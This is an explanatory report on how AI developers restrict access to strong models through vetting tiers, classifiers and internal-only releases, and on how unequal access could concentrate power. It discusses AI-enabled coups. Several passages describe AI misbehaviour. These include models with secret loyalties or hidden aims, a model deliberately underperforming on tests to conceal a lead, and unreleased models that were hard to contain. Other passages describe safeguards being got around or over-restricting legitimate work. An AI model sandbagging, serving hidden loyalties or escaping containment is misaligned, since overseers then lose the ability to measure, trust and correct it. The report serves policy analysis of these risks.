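# Who Controls Access to AI Capability: Safeguards, Gatekeepers and the Concentration of Power

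## How AI safeguards give a capability to some and refuse it to others

AI safeguards are the measures that companies and governments take to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether the harm starts with the system or its user. Many safeguards treat every user alike, but some allow certain people to use capabilities that they deny to others. For example, a security researcher vetted by a developer can ask a model to break into a test network and get working code, while an unvetted user who makes the same request gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Safeguards that distinguish between people in this way are *access controls*, and the person or body that decides who passes one is its *gatekeeper*.

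Two leading AI companies now offer their strongest hacking capabilities only to approved users, an arrangement known as *trusted access*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

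### Why restrict a capability at all

Safeguards usually give a capability to some people and refuse it to others because it is *dual use*, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. A request often doesn't show which the user intends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The person may be preparing a Fourth of July display or building a bomb.

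Computer security has many such cases. Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an intruder could use, and code that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. A defender has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, and often writes an exploit to confirm that the problem is real. An attacker does the same work but doesn't repair the vulnerability. Axios described a test on a publicly known flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Windows operating system. Mythos produced an exploit for it in 31 minutes. An organisation that installs updates once a month could be exposed to such an exploit for weeks.

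In biology the evidence is more preliminary. When it launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into the body. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. It beat specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, but Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so predicting it is still far from being able to design a weapon.

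If a developer released such a model to everyone, it would arm attackers along with defenders, but withholding it from everyone would leave defenders without its help against anyone who builds or steals something similar. Giving it only to some people creates a gatekeeper who decides who gets access, and avoids both problems only if that gatekeeper can tell defenders from attackers.

### Limits for everyone and limits for some

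Some safeguards restrict all users alike, so nobody has to prove who they are. In training GPT-5, OpenAI penalized answers that broke its safety policies and rewarded the rest for being helpful. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model gives a reason for not fully complying and refers the user to the appropriate manuals. A professional pyrotechnician and a bomb-maker get the same answer, which gives the professional less help than the job requires.

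Anthropic screened each request to Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems, and sent the requests they caught to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average is a little misleading. At launch, the classifiers caught most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have been sent to the older model constantly. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity screening lifted. Their access depended on permission, since Mythos 5 cost the same per word of output as Fable 5.

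### Who holds the model

A developer can give a capability to some people and refuse it to others only if it controls access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it on their own machines, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot withdraw access from people who already have a copy.

Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (a channel for requests from other software) and get back only the answer. The developer can monitor what people ask, close an account, or change the rules at any time.

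Developers also keep versions of their models for themselves. A *helpful-only model* is trained to answer without the refusals of the public version. Developers can have good reasons for making one. For example, a laboratory that wants to know whether its model could help build a weapon learns little if the model refuses the test questions. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, since approval for cyber work leaves the safeguards in other fields in place. But because helpful-only versions exist, "a limit for everyone" applies to every customer but not necessarily to the developer's own staff.

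Some models never reach customers in any version. Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A few people have *exclusive access* when they can use AI capabilities much stronger than those available to anyone else. A company can gain such access by withholding a model it sincerely believes is too dangerous to sell.

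### Six parts of an access control

In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at a regional hospital suspects a vulnerability in the software that stores patient records. She asks a public model for an exploit so that she can prove the problem to the supplier, but the model's screening blocks her request. She then applies for a version with fewer restrictions. This example uses the actual rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's scheme for security professionals, as of October 2026.

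The first issue she faces is the *capability covered*, meaning what the control restricts. The programme's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes checking whether a vulnerability is real. The next tier, Red Team Access, includes developing exploits and staging authorised attacks on one's own systems. In her daily work these tasks overlap, and Anthropic decides where one ends and the next begins.

A company that decides which uses of its model to restrict can restrict those that threaten its own business. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an outcry over limits on the use of Fable 5 for AI research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to do frontier AI research with its top model while hindering others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the charge that AI companies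 use safety to justify monopoly. These complaints do not prove a bad motive, but the restricted capability was the one competitors need. Such restrictions are the first place to look for *capture*, in which an access control comes to serve its gatekeeper, or someone who controls the gatekeeper, instead of its public purpose.

The next element is the *criterion*, the rule or judgement that determines who qualifies. Defense Access is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure and even individuals. For Red Team Access, a hospital would need, among other things, evidence of its testers' skill, such as professional certifications, and proof of a security programme. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would count as proof, as would a year-old scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Much of this measures how well an organisation documents itself, so a poor hospital with one excellent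 engineer may fail while a rich one with a mediocre team passes. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, which also depends on the reviewer's unstated judgement.

Somebody then has to establish that the applicant fits. This is the *check of identity or evidence*. The engineer must show a physical government document, such as a passport, as Anthropic does not accept employee badges. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the documents under rules that Anthropic sets. The engineer also supplies the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describes her work. The passport and registration number establish who she is and that the hospital exists, but the reviewer has to infer whether she means well.

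Suppose she passes. For a hosted model, the *enforcement point*, where refusal takes effect, is on the company's side, in the classifiers and the settings of the customer's account. On plans for larger organisations, approval alone does not turn on access. The hospital's own administrator is a second gatekeeper, who has to assign the access to particular roles or workspaces and could leave the engineer out. Even if she gets access, Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers may block some work that her tier permits.

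An *override* is the power to grant, lift or withdraw access outside the ordinary criterion. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and the company itself judges whether a violation took place. A government may hold an override too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off every customer rather than try to separate out the foreign nationals. Even customers that met every written condition lost access, though it later returned.

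Overrides can also give people access, and these cases tend to attract less notice. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and conversed with its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not screen out even unsophisticated threats. An access control is only as strict as its widest exemption, and an outsider reading the published rules would not have found this one.

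Finally, *recourse* is what a refused party can do, such as ask for reasons, appeal or go to court. If Anthropic turns the engineer down, she can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps an applicant who was missing a certificate. It helps much less if the applicant thinks the criterion is wrong or the reviewer misread the file, because the new application goes back to the same company.

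### From staged release to structured access

Before developers vetted customers, they limited access by publishing slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions wrote better, and so might be better at producing fake news, impersonating people by email or flooding social media with abuse. The first version had 124 million parameters (another word for weights). Under this approach, called *staged release*, versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came nine months after the first. In the meantime, GPT-2 already had a small group of approved users. Four research institutions got early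 access to the larger versions to study misuse, bias and detection, some of them under a signed non-commercial agreement.

During the delay, OpenAI's monitoring of public forums found little beyond some talk of misuse, mostly from people without the skill to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that states and organised criminals are harder to monitor. The lack of observed misuse over those nine months could mean that the delay worked or that there was never much danger. The limits of delaying release are clearer, because students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By the end, OpenAI's team accepted that withholding the largest version would not stop a motivated group from reproducing it.

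Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts of a model secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and planned to release the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The theory behind today's arrangements came from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers had been wrong to focus on which information to publish, because they can let people use a model for some purposes and not others without giving them the file. He classed the release of GPT-2 as only "selective disclosure", because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and because OpenAI had no control over them once they were out.

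Shevlane's best illustration is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane thought this problem applied to how-to information in general, since no amount of it lets people do only good things. People can also pass information on easily, and nobody can take it back.

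His alternative was *structured access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its servers and applies two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and for which purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. Anthropic's tiers for security work recognisably descend from this idea.

Shevlane recognised the obvious objection that the scheme centralises power in the hands of AI developers, and gave two replies. One was that open release distributes less power than people suppose. It lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and the gains often go to those who are already powerful. He noted that the wide availability of handcuffs has not spread the power of arrest. Nor can an employee simply put the boss under AI surveillance. This argument seems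 right, but it is only a reason not to expect too much of openness, and it does nothing to reduce the power of the company that controls access.

The other reply was that access decisions need not belong to the company. Governments could set the standards, as they do for the sale of alcohol to minors, or independent civil society bodies could. A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access after an unflattering finding. This part of the case for structured access depends on institutions that had yet to be built. By mid-2026, RUSI found the standards still fragmented, with AI companies setting them ad hoc and governments starting to assert claims of their own. RUSI accepted that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of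 access, but complained about accountability. The hospital engineer could likewise ask who holds each of the six parts and to whom they answer.

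## Why unequal access to AI can concentrate power

Access controls leave some people with better AI than others, at least for a time. Usually the advantage is limited to one kind of work. For example, a bank whose security team can use Mythos will find more of its own vulnerabilities than a hospital that can't. But if the gap grew large enough, and few enough people had the better AI, they might use it to take power over everyone else.

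In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in detail how unequal access to AI could concentrate power. They expect AI to surpass the best human experts at skills that help people seize power, such as designing weapons, planning political strategy, persuading and hacking. If everyone had such AI, rival groups could still keep one another in check. But they think access will narrow until a few people have far stronger AI than anyone else. Those people could then use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and supporters that seizing power has required until now.

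They are writing about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion systems, if each were as efficient as a human brain. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even one million systems would be a very large staff for one company.

### How access narrows

Power can become concentrated in a few AI developers, or even one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. AI also resembles a natural monopoly, because a developer pays a huge sum up front and then very little to serve each extra customer. The first company whose AI can do AI research could gain a growing lead over its rivals. A government might also merge competing projects into one to keep powerful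 AI from terrorists and hostile states. A US congressional commission has already called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

A developer with a long lead could extend it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors. Davidson and colleagues note that national security would be a plausible justification for such restrictions.

So far the evidence for this part of the argument is mixed. Davidson and colleagues count four groups that trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty that have done so since. The computing power needed to match a given result also falls about threefold a year, which helps latecomers. Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker than the forces for concentration, and they may be right in the long run. But the field was still far from a single project in September 2026,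 when the four best models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Access looks more likely to narrow inside companies. In early 2025 many employees of AI companies could use helpful-only models, and the public got a more restricted version months later. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep the most dangerous capabilities from most of their own staff as well. But employees would find it hard to refuse a chief executive who demanded unrestricted and unmonitored access, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, or a head of state who demanded it on national security grounds.

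Automation could further shrink the group with access. Today a company has to give its researchers good models because they do the research. If AI systems did it instead, the company could revoke the researchers' access or dismiss them, and a few executives might direct the whole effort. Fewer people would also be left to notice and report anything improper.

Even people with the same model may not have equal capabilities. OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, when it used little computation per question and about 80% when it used a lot. Senior executives influence how a company divides its computing power, so they can give their own projects more. They might also conceal how far ahead they are by having a model loyal to them deliberately do badly in tests.

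### Lead times pace

How much exclusive access is worth depends on how soon other people get an equally good model and how much AI improves in the meantime. As a rough calculation:

advantage = length of the lead × pace of progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that open-weight models trailed closed models by about four months in 2026. At the recent pace of progress, that gap in ability was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A lead of that size is useful, but it is unlikely to enable anyone to overthrow a government.

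The same four months could matter much more if progress sped up. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's own estimate of a 40% chance that three years' worth of progress would occur in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That would be nine times the recent pace. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

| Length of lead | Recent pace | Three times the pace | Nine times the pace |
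|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months of progress | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 months | 4 months of progress | 1 year | 3 years |
| 6 months | 6 months of progress | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

Davidson and Houlden (2025) later published the model behind the estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. These systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, so they can improve it further. In the model, software initially improves between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

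The pace of progress then depends on *r*, Davidson and Houlden's measure of the returns to software research. It compares the extra research that better AI can do with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Each doubling of the software's quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where *p* is a positive number that accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down again. Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

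When the model was run many times with values drawn from these ranges, about 40% of runs produced three years of progress in four months, and about 10% produced ten years of progress in the same time. The model keeps the company's computing power constant, so better software has to produce the whole gain. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal pace. Since software accounts for only about half of recent AI progress, it has to improve eighteen times as fast as before to reach that pace alone.

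Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. Holding computing power constant probably makes the result too slow. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk, which may make it too fast. The 40% applies only once AI has replaced all the researchers. In August 2026 Anthropic reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research more quickly, according to Axios, but that is well short of the full replacement the calculation starts from.

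Delays in access can also add up. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. If a company uses a model for three months before selling it, and an open-weight equivalent takes another four months to appear, the company's staff are seven months ahead of anyone who relies on open models.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Davidson and colleagues expected safety concerns to cause much of the narrowing in access to AI. Companies would withhold their models' strongest hacking and weapons capabilities from the public, release everything else more slowly, and limit what their own staff could do. Each step may be sensible, but it also increases the lead of anyone who isn't bound by it.

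Some of this has since happened. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but said the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The company would at first offer the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Companies don't always withhold models for safety reasons. Anthropic's staff heavily used Model 2, an unreleased model stronger than Mythos, for coding, agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. It described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in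 capability. Outsiders are unlikely to measure the company's lead any better.

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest internal models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

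One proposal was to reserve future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for use inside the companies that train them, though outsiders might still get products built with them, for instance in science or mathematics. Another was to stop training new models altogether. The first would concentrate power, because a company's lead over the public can grow with every new model it trains but doesn't release. Stopping training would have the opposite effect, because it gives others time to catch up.

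OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson was talking about safety, but the remark also applies to power, because executives can still misuse a model that customers can't reach.

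The employees' fears complicate the exclusive-access argument, because if the people who built a model can't control it, a would-be dictator may not be able to either. Davidson and colleagues answer that an AI with hidden aims of its own might help a coup succeed and only later push the plotters aside. The plotters' removal would do little to help anyone else.

### What a coup needs besides AI

Even with a brilliant adviser, a chief executive has no army to carry out a coup. Davidson himself explained this difficulty in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won, typically by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If nobody contradicts them, a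 minority can prevail over a majority that would have preferred to resist.

After a coup, the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually gave power back because so much of society opposed it. In established democracies, soldiers rarely attempt a coup because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

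AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could have the army's systems built to obey that leader alone, a developer could give them a secret loyalty, or someone could hack them. These three methods require an army that already relies widely on fully autonomous weapons. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of the army could be enough if the other systems did nothing during the crisis. The fourth is to build a new force quickly and in secret, which requires factories and materials as well as clever designs.

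In an *executive coup*, which needs much less hardware, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one by one, as Davidson says happened in Venezuela. The leader and the opposition spend years trying to outmanoeuvre each other, and superior AI advice could help whichever side has it, particularly if that side can deny the other the same advice. The size of the advantage is uncertain because, Davidson and colleagues say, it isn't clear how far AI will surpass people at political strategy.

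They also make no claim about how many powerful people would attempt a coup. They think the most likely culprit would start with a more modest aim and take further opportunities as they arise. Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. This estimate is a personal judgement and includes coups that rely on loyal AI systems as well as those that rely on exclusive access.

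Exclusive access to AI is dangerous mainly when someone wants more power and either institutions are automated or that person holds an office that already gives them command over people. Heads of state hold such an office. Most AI executives don't, although their products may end up inside institutions that have one.

Concentrated development may not give anyone concentrated control. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an online essay, points out that a few companies can build nearly all the leading models while millions of customers decide what the models do. A commenter objected that companies dominating development or services could easily cut off access once AI began to advance very quickly. The essayist replied by comparing them to Amazon, which owns the servers it rents out but lets customers run more or less what they like because it depends on the rent.

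After the government order of June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customers despite the cost to its business, which supports the commenter's argument. The comparison with Amazon also fails for internal-only models, because they have no outside customers.

### Restrictions also stop would-be usurpers

Access controls can make some coups harder, because most people who might want to seize power don't run a country or an AI company. An army officer or a rich extremist who wants Mythos's hacking skills has to pass the same vetting as the hospital engineer. If Anthropic released those skills to everyone, such a person would need fewer accomplices to disable a ministry or a power grid at a critical moment.

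Davidson and colleagues largely accept this and would vary access by capability. They recommend making AI for strategy, forecasting and persuasion public wherever possible, because a monopoly on these skills could be dangerous and sharing them is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They would allow powerful weapons research only under oversight by both the executive and the legislature. They would give access to hacking capabilities first to the defenders of the most important systems, then to more people as those systems became secure, with close monitoring of use.

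By this standard, Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity and biology seem reasonable. Its limits on AI research are harder to defend, since Davidson and colleagues want many independent parties to have the strongest research capabilities. An internal-only model is harder still to defend, because a company that withholds the whole model also withholds its political and strategic advice, which Davidson and colleagues most want shared.

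It therefore matters whether the restriction also applies to the people at the top. A classifier on customer accounts does not stop an executive who can ask for a helpful-only model and have the logging turned off. Anthropic's contractor platforms went without biological-weapons filters for almost a year, apparently through an oversight, but someone who wanted such an exemption could presumably arrange one. The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose mostly aim to prevent this, for instance by giving several outside parties the same access as the executives.

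### How soon open-weight models catch up

Nobody can keep exclusive access for long if anyone can soon download an equivalent model. Epoch AI found that the wait averaged four months from January to May 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that this was slightly longer than in October 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, dated December 3. It matches each open-weight model with the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323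 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than all of these models, with 368 points.

These figures probably understate the lead that matters for power. Raschka compares open models with public ones, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

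Open models also seem to be further behind in hacking, one of the skills that access controls are meant to restrict. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

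Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot could not vet people who download the weights, so it limited the capability for everyone, including defenders. The limit was fairly mild, since the model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

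At today's pace, open-weight models are a good answer to the exclusive-access argument, because a lead of three to seven months gives its holder better tools but hardly a different kind of power. That answer weakens as progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If progress were nine times as fast and the lag in months stayed the same, the ratio would be 2^7.2, or nearly 150. The 150 is only a rough illustration, but it shows why a lag that seems harmless now might matter if progress speeds up.

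Catching up also depends on a company choosing to publish its model's weights and a government allowing it. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Downloaded weights are also of limited use to anyone who can't afford the computers to run them well.

### Openness, resilience and misuse

The case for openness began from much the same concern as the exclusive-access argument. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responded to proposals that governments license the development of powerful models. Howard argued that anyone with the full model would have far more power than people limited to a "safe" service such as ChatGPT, so licensing would entrench the companies that held the models. He also argued that power-hungry people would try to steal the weights, or to work their way into the companies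 and the licensing board. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

Howard thought that large companies and most governments could train a competitive model for around $100 million. By 2026 the full cost of a new frontier model had reached billions of dollars, which makes his worry about concentration more pressing but his proposed solution less convincing. He also reasoned that developing a model can't do harm, because a model only does harm when someone uses it, but companies use their models long before they release them. Mills reports that unreleased models have since caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

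More recent advocates of openness take the dangers more seriously. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, accepts that Mythos can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities and that a temporary restriction may have been right. But it argues that restriction works only briefly and draws money and attention away from *resilience*, meaning systems that can withstand attacks no matter who has the tools. People still have to repair the flaws Mythos finds, and those who do this work were already struggling to keep up with reports. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

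The think tank predicted in June that an open equivalent of Mythos would appear within a year. An open model came close in general ability after five months. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model had already passed Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by Raschka's measure. This doesn't show that Kimi matches Mythos at hacking, because safeguards limit Fable 5's use for hacking and Moonshot had reduced Kimi's hacking skills. Still, the speed of this progress is a reason to doubt that restriction will hold for years.

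In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. He agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best AI only if a few companies allow it. His example is Fable 5, which at launch could give weaker answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, without telling them. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible two days later, but Konwinski thought the company had been wrong to assume that the decision was its to make.

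He proposes a research commons with its own large computers, shared by universities, companies and the public sector. He admits it wouldn't match the budgets of the biggest AI companies. It would give more people the expertise to check what those companies say, but probably wouldn't remove their lead.

The main counterargument is that a developer can't undo an open release or keep its safeguards in place. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days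 of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

Both sides can cite the British findings. Open models helped the attackers, as advocates of restriction had feared, but so did resold access to closed models, which means some people had got around the access controls. The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The Stimson Center argues much the same. But a small hospital or town council may have known for years what good practice was without being able to pay for it.

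Resilience also offers less protection in biology than in software. A software company can release a fix within days, while a vaccine against an engineered virus would take months to develop and longer to distribute. A restriction that delays such a virus by half a year may be worth considerable inconvenience to biologists.

Judging by how far open models lag behind, restricting a model can currently delay the spread of its computer security capabilities by about six months. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems if they have access to the restricted model or to someone who does. During that time, the people who control the model are ahead of everyone else.

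## How AI companies vet customers for restricted models

Defenders benefit from a head start only if the company that controls the model lets the right people use it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both first gave access to small groups of users and later let many more security professionals apply.

Their programmes are examples of *differential access*, a strategy of giving defenders a capability earlier than attackers, or in a stronger form. Its advocates offer developers three approaches. Developers can *promote access* to low-risk capabilities, for instance by publishing a model or subsidising its use. They can *manage access* to riskier ones by checking users' identities and limiting what each user can do. They can *deny by default* access to the most dangerous capabilities and admit only a few selected users.

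Whether a defender should get access to a restricted model depends on how capable the model is, how competent the defender is, and how much harm would follow if someone broke into the defender's systems. A water utility may be critical but have too few staff to use a hacking model safely. Someone else could then use the model to test the utility's systems without giving the utility access. The strategy leaves these judgements to the developer, and its advocates offer the criteria as guidance, not enforceable rules.

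### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first denied access to almost everyone. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, to about 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected less careful developers to have something similar before long. The partners were supposed to repair their software before that happened.

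Organisations that wanted to join had no formal programme to apply to. They spent two months lobbying Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

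This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including hospitals outside Glasswing. But the criterion favours organisations that are already large, and small ones can do nothing to meet it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200.

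In August, Anthropic found a way to serve more people with Mythos 5 without vetting each of them. Business customers on its Enterprise plan could now use Claude Security to have the model scan their code. The product returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a customer who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm than one who can steer the model. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so this approach relies heavily on customers scanning only code they own.

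### One model, two products

The classifiers are the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, the classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. If they detect none of these, Fable answers as Mythos would.

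When a classifier caught a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Software that used the API received a refusal labeled with the category of reason, unless its developer had arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic lifts the classifiers for approved Mythos users in the field their approval covers.

Anthropic still sells its top model this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. The difference is large in hacking, where Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in the June tests because Opus usually answered in its place.

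Anyone can buy Fable, so vetting Mythos users achieves little if Fable's users can get past its classifiers. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

Biologists need a separate approval. In June Anthropic planned to give a few researchers the model without its biology and chemistry limits but with its cybersecurity limits still in place. Scientists can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

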